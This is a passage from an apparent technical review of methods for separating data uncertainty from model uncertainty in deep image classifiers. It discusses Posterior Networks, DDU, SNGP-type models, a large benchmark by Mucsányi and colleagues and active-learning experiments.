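Kendall and Gal's 2017 method combines noisy logits with dropout. It averages the softmax probabilities over many draws of the noise, then repeats this with different random units switched off. Mucsányi and colleagues use 30 of these dropout masks. Each mask acts as a separate model, so differences between the masks' averages count as model uncertainty, and the uncertainty within each average counts as data uncertainty.

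As with HetSNGP's draws, the order of averaging matters. In the earlier terrier example with two equally likely noise draws, the average prediction has an entropy of 1.13 bits. If every dropout mask gives this average, the entropy formula assigns all 1.13 bits to data uncertainty. If the program instead treats the two noise draws as two models, the formula assigns 0.42 bits to data uncertainty and 0.71 to model uncertainty, even though the noise represents disagreement between annotators.

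A Posterior Network gets both numbers from something like a count of similar training images. For each class $c$, it learns a density $p(z \mid c)$ that describes where the images of that class lie among the network's features $z$. It multiplies this density by the number $n_c$ of training images in the class and adds one:

$$\beta_c = 1 + n_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

These values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Their proportions give the prediction, and their sum determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around it. The table shows three images with the classes Norwich terrier, Norfolk terrier and elephant. The last column is the standard deviation of the Norwich probability under the Dirichlet distribution.

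| Image | $\beta$ | Predicted probabilities | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful breed, many similar training images | 61, 41, 1 | 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Doubtful breed, few similar training images | 4, 3, 1 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Far from all training images | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 |

The densities vanish far from the data and the prediction becomes uniform, as it should under the minimax argument for SNGP. One term in the training loss pushes the Dirichlet distribution towards the given label, and another keeps it spread out. The user has to choose how to weight the two terms, so the size of the model uncertainty depends partly on that choice.

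In Fortuin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the Posterior Network was 72.8% accurate on clean images, against 80.8% for the plain network, and its NLL was twice as high (1.60 against 0.79). On corrupted images its accuracy was only about a point lower (44.4% against 45.5%). The Posterior Network requires more computation as the number of classes grows, because each class has its own density model, but Mucsányi and colleagues ran it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as did Hofman and colleagues.

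Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates model uncertainty and data uncertainty from different parts of an ordinary network. It trains the network with spectral normalisation, then fits one normal distribution per class to the features just before the output layer. If an input's features have a low total density under these distributions, this indicates high model uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax probabilities indicates data uncertainty.

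A network with a single feature shows where this works. In the upper half of the table, the feature's values are centred on −1 for Norwich terriers and 1 for Norfolk terriers. Both breeds have a standard deviation of 1 and the same number of images. In the lower half, the values are centred on −4 and 4. The softmax gives the correct probabilities for these distributions.

| Centres of the two breeds | Position of the image | Model uncertainty (minus log density) | Data uncertainty (entropy) |
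|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0, halfway between them | 1.4 | 1 bit |
| −1 and 1 | 6, far outside | 14.1 | nearly 0 |
| −4 and 4 | 4, in the middle of one breed | 1.6 | nearly 0 |
| −4 and 4 | 0, halfway between them | 8.9 | 1 bit |

When the breeds overlap in feature space, DDU distinguishes very well between ambiguous images that resemble the training data and unfamiliar images. If training has pushed the breeds far apart, however, an ambiguous image between them also falls in an almost empty region, and DDU assigns it both kinds of uncertainty. That may be right, because few training images looked like it. But the two numbers are then not independent, and how closely they are related depends on how the network arranges its features.

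### A benchmark of separation

Mucsányi and colleagues tested 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and all but DUQ on ImageNet, where DUQ had memory and stability problems. The methods include SNGP, the heteroscedastic classifier, HET-XL, deep ensembles and the three methods described above, but not HetSNGP. On ImageNet they trained each method for 50 epochs, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50, and repeated the best settings with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce several possible predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into two parts.

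The two parts were almost the same measurement. Mucsányi and colleagues compared them by rank correlation, which is 1 if both numbers rank the images the same way and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Another formula, based on divergences between the predictions, gave similar results. Testing on corrupted images, which should raise model uncertainty in particular, hardly lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

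Some correlation between the two uncertainty estimates is legitimate, because ImageNet has fewer training images in regions where labels are doubtful, so doubtful images also tend to be less familiar. To estimate how much correlation this causes, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's model uncertainty with the disagreement between human annotators. The rank correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the much higher correlations between the methods' two estimates come from the formulas rather than the data.

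This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Annotators agree completely on many images, which creates ties and keeps any rank correlation with their disagreement below 1. The methods' best estimates of data uncertainty have a correlation of only about 0.46 with this disagreement. An epistemic estimate with a correlation of 0.45 therefore tracks it about as well as anything in the benchmark, so this figure can't be a tight limit on how strongly the two uncertainties are related.

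The two uncertainty estimates can also have a high rank correlation and still separate well on a few images. Suppose they rank 100 images in the same order, except that the highest and lowest images are swapped. The rank correlation is still 0.88. The methods could therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty for the rare snow leopard and the terrier in the hedge, even if both estimates rank all the easy photographs in the same order.

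Tests of what the two uncertainty estimates can predict make this charitable reading less plausible. On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate, which should measure unfamiliarity, was notably good at predicting where annotators disagree. The aleatoric estimate, which should measure doubtful labels, was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images. The gap was notable for the Gaussian process layer without spectral normalisation, SNGP's closest relative in the benchmark.

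However, the detection test can reflect data uncertainty as well as model uncertainty. Its OOD images come from ImageNet-C at the second of five severities, and a corruption can hide what a person needs to see to identify the object. If fog covers a terrier's ears, an estimate of data uncertainty should rise. Mucsányi and colleagues recognise this problem in another experiment, where they don't use the human labels above severity two because stronger corruption might change the annotators' votes.

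Another problem is that the formula counts disagreement between the heteroscedastic classifier's draws as model uncertainty, as in the terrier example, where it misassigned 0.71 bits. A high correlation for this classifier is therefore weak evidence about Collier and colleagues' original claim that the noise describes the labels. In their 2025 work on predictions without random draws, Mucsányi and colleagues likewise list the heteroscedastic classifier with SNGP and the Laplace approximation among the methods for capturing epistemic uncertainty. But Fortuin and colleagues add the same noise to SNGP because they consider it aleatoric.

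### Which method is best at what?

Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the methods on individual tasks. They calculated up to 14 uncertainty scores from each method's predictions and kept the best one for each task, so a method's result does not depend on the score its inventors recommend.

| Task on ImageNet | Methods that stood out |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images (severity two) | Mahalanobis |
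| Predicting disagreement between annotators | None |
| Predicting which answers are wrong | Posterior Network, evidential deep learning |
| Withholding the most uncertain answers | None, as nearly all do well |
| Calibration | Laplace approximation, temperature scaling |

Several of the best-performing methods had an advantage in how they were trained. The Mahalanobis detector measures distances between features in several layers and uses a mixture of clean and corrupted images to learn how to weight the layers. Here, the corrupted images had the same corruptions, at the same severity, as those in the test. Shallow and deep ensembles did better than the detector at severity three, and at severities four and five it was worse than a plain network. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which did well on calibration, both use held-out images to adjust their predictions.

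DDU was the worst method at detecting the corrupted images, with an AUROC of 0.675. This seems to contradict Gillis and Trappenberg, who rate it among the best for OOD detection. But the tasks differ, because a mildly corrupted photograph still shows a known class and may keep features typical of that class. DDU's density could therefore detect unknown objects well but light fog poorly.

To test estimates of data uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's scores with annotators' answers from the ImageNet relabelling that Tran and colleagues also used. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46, and the heteroscedastic classifiers, which have a special mechanism for label noise, showed no clear advantage over an ordinary softmax. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether learned noise identifies images with doubtful labels. Because the human labels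 contain ties, nobody knows how high a perfect method would score.

Posterior Networks and evidential deep learning, which predicts a Dirichlet distribution directly from the logits, were clearly the best at predicting which of their own answers were wrong, but they were also less accurate. When Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods, the advantage disappeared. It also disappears when classifiers may withhold uncertain answers and are scored on their accuracy on the rest, because a less accurate classifier starts from a lower level. That explains why Hofman and colleagues, who used such a score, found both methods consistently worse than a single ordinary network.

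A single overall uncertainty score is more dependable than separate scores for the two kinds. On ImageNet, every method except Mahalanobis remained almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones as Mucsányi and colleagues increased the corruption, even though accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10, the methods got worse at this as accuracy fell. The ranking of the methods also differed greatly between the datasets. For predicting annotators' disagreement, the rank correlation between the datasets was only 0.08, so the best method on CIFAR-10 may well be mediocre on ImageNet.

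Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining two separate estimators instead of splitting one prediction. Their example pairs the Mahalanobis distance, for model uncertainty, with the uncertainty of a plain network, for data uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.15. They suspect this works because the estimates come from different parts of the network, whereas the entropy formula calculates both from the same logits. The idea is promising, but disentanglement requires good performance as well as low correlation, and the Mahalanobis detector performed well mainly at the severity it had trained on.

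### Does more training data reduce the right number?

If the split works, more training data should reduce only the model uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this by training networks from scratch on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10, following a similar study by de Jong and colleagues. The table shows each part of the entropy, averaged over the test images, for five of the methods.

| Method | Data uncertainty, 10% → 100% | Model uncertainty, 10% → 100% |
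|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.235 → 0.084 | 0.161 → 0.037 |
| Kendall and Gal | 0.184 → 0.080 | 0.109 → 0.034 |
| Heteroscedastic | 0.200 → 0.088 | 0.004 → 0.001 |
| SNGP | 0.201 → 0.058 | 0.016 → 0.000 |
| Posterior Network | 0.480 → 0.118 | 0.008 → 0.001 |

For every method in the table, the estimated data uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, falls by more than half when the training set is larger. Both columns use the same test images and labels, so the labels can't explain the change. Most of the data uncertainty estimated with the small training sets must have been model uncertainty that more training images removed.

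SNGP's figures are the most relevant to HetSNGP. After SNGP is trained on a tenth of the data, the formula classes 93% of its uncertainty as data uncertainty, even though one would expect most of it to come from a lack of examples. The deep ensemble does better, at 59%. One reason for the difference is that SNGP's variance covers only the output weights. If the hidden layers have not learned to recognise a frog properly, all plausible output weights give similarly vague predictions. Because these predictions agree, the formula counts their vagueness as data uncertainty.

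Model uncertainty falls by a larger factor than data uncertainty for all five methods, so the split contains some information. With the deep ensemble, model uncertainty falls to less than a quarter of its first value and data uncertainty to just over a third. But a user with only one trained network can't make this comparison and would have to take the large first number at face value.

### What the entropy formula can and can't measure

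Mucsányi and colleagues cite several theoretical analyses that criticize the formula itself, including one by Wimmer and colleagues (2023) on whether conditional entropy (the expected entropy) and mutual information are appropriate measures of the two uncertainties. One reason for doubt is that the two parts must add up to the total entropy, which can't exceed $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes, so a large amount of one leaves little room for the other.

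Complete ignorance shows the effect. If a model considers every possible set of class probabilities equally plausible, its average prediction is uniform and its total entropy is at the maximum. In natural logarithms, the expected entropy is then

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$$

Converted to bits, this gives the following split:

| Classes | Total | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
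|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 9.36 | 0.61 |

With 1,000 possible classes, a model with no information about an image would therefore have 94% of its uncertainty attributed to the label. A Posterior Network is in this state far from its training data, where it predicts a uniform Dirichlet distribution, with every value of $\beta$ equal to one. In the two-class example from the beginning, two nearly certain models that contradicted each other had a mutual information of 0.92 bits, more than three times that of a uniform Dirichlet distribution over two classes.

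One can defend the formula by reading its first term literally, as the uncertainty one should expect to remain after learning the true probabilities. If all sets of probabilities are equally plausible, that uncertainty should be large, because most sets spread the probability over many classes. The unreasonable part is the assumption that they are equally plausible, since hardly any photograph leaves people undecided between hundreds of classes. But this reading also means that the first term depends on what is assumed in the absence of evidence, so it doesn't measure the label noise.

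There is also a third source of error, which neither term covers. If every network trained on the available photographs recognises snow leopards by the snow, they may all give a snow leopard on bare rock a probability of 0.2. They don't disagree, and the label is not in doubt, yet they are all wrong. The divergence-based formula in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark takes account of this. If $\pi^*$ stands for the true label probabilities, $\pi$ for the prediction of one possible model and $\tilde\pi$ for a kind of average of these predictions, the expected loss is

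$$\underbrace{H(\pi^*)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi)\bigr]}_{\text{model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)}_{\text{bias}}$$

For the snow leopard, the first two terms are zero and the bias is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. A network can't calculate the bias for a new image because doing so requires the true probabilities. On ImageNet, most methods' uncertainty scores nevertheless had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the bias, far higher than their correlation with the annotators' disagreement. The scores are evidently good at indicating where a network is likely to be wrong, but much worse at identifying the cause.

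A more basic objection is that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is a matter of convention, as with the second photograph, which shows the terrier's ears. Annotators raise the same difficulty. Hofman and colleagues treat annotation as part of the process that generates the data, and deliberately leave aside whether the annotators' uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Annotators who have never heard of Norfolk terriers will label even a clear photograph inconsistently, and settling the breed will take a label from someone like a dog breeder rather than more labels from the same people.

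The distinction still has some use despite this objection. Once a user has fixed the annotators, the kind of photograph and the type of network, whether more data would reduce the uncertainty is a factual question. The answer may not hold for another user who can hire the breeder.

### Label noise far from the training data

Like the heteroscedastic classifier's, HetSNGP's label noise can be large or small far from the training data. A noise layer with two inputs shows why. The first, $a$, is 1 if the terrier's ears are hidden and 0 if they are visible. The second, $b$, is 1 for pencil lines and 0 for everything else. The layer computes the standard deviation of the noise as

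$$d = 2a + wb$$

All training images are photographs, so $b$ is always zero and the weight $w$ has no effect on the training loss. For a drawing of a terrier with visible ears, the network predicts no label noise if $w = 0$ and noise with a standard deviation of 10 if $w = 10$. A penalty on large weights would favour $w = 0$, but not because of any evidence about how people label drawings.

The label noise estimate is therefore also subject to model uncertainty. A model could represent this by keeping several plausible noise layers, as a HetSNGP ensemble does implicitly. A single HetSNGP has only one noise layer, and its Gaussian process covers the mean logits but not the noise scales. Its model variance can indicate that an image is unfamiliar, but it provides no separate measure of how uncertain the label noise estimate is for that image.

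For images of unknown classes, the label noise may not have a correct value. If annotators had to label a photograph of a rabbit "cat" or "dog", their answers would depend on how they reacted to an absurd question. But the question makes sense for a cartoon of a cat, and one could check the network's estimate of the label noise by asking several people to label the cartoon.

Estimates of data uncertainty do not always fail on unfamiliar images. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, they detected corrupted photographs well. But those photographs came from familiar classes, and the test measured only whether the estimate rose, not whether it matched what annotators would say about the damaged picture.

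### Is a rough separation still useful?

The practical reason to estimate model and data uncertainty separately is to help with decisions such as which images to label next. In active learning, people train a network on a few labelled images, then repeatedly use it to choose more images to label. Choosing images with high model uncertainty should avoid wasting money on labels for images that are inherently ambiguous, such as a terrier obscured by a hedge.

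Hofman and colleagues found no such advantage. They tested many uncertainty methods on two collections of tabular data and on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labelled examples. On the tabular data, they added 1,000 more in each of ten rounds and repeated the experiment ten times. Total uncertainty consistently beat model uncertainty on the tabular data and did at least as well on CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, no method beat labelling the examples for which an ordinary network's two highest class probabilities were closest, and most methods did not beat choosing examples at random for an ordinary network.

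Deep ensembles and two related methods did best on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they were better classifiers. Even when trained on randomly chosen images, they matched the ordinary network that chose its images by the gap between its top two classes. Hofman and colleagues suspect that labels for images near the boundary between two classes are useful for training even though data uncertainty is high there. This is plausible because a network that is still learning can't yet distinguish ambiguous images from difficult ones.

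These experiments do not test the terrier argument decisively. CIFAR-10 has few doubtful labels, as Hofman and colleagues point out, so little money can be wasted on them. They also note that choosing by model uncertainty can work only as well as the estimate of that uncertainty. The two parts of the entropy follow each other closely, so the results may reflect the quality of the estimates more than the soundness of the principle.

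Hofman and colleagues did observe the intended separation in an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that learns from one example at a time. They applied it to a stream of data whose inputs suddenly changed. Model uncertainty rose sharply and then fell as the forest learned about the new region, while data uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisy. This is a single illustration, and the model is much simpler than an image classifier. But in that stream the two measures would have supported different decisions, since waiting for more examples reduced model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.
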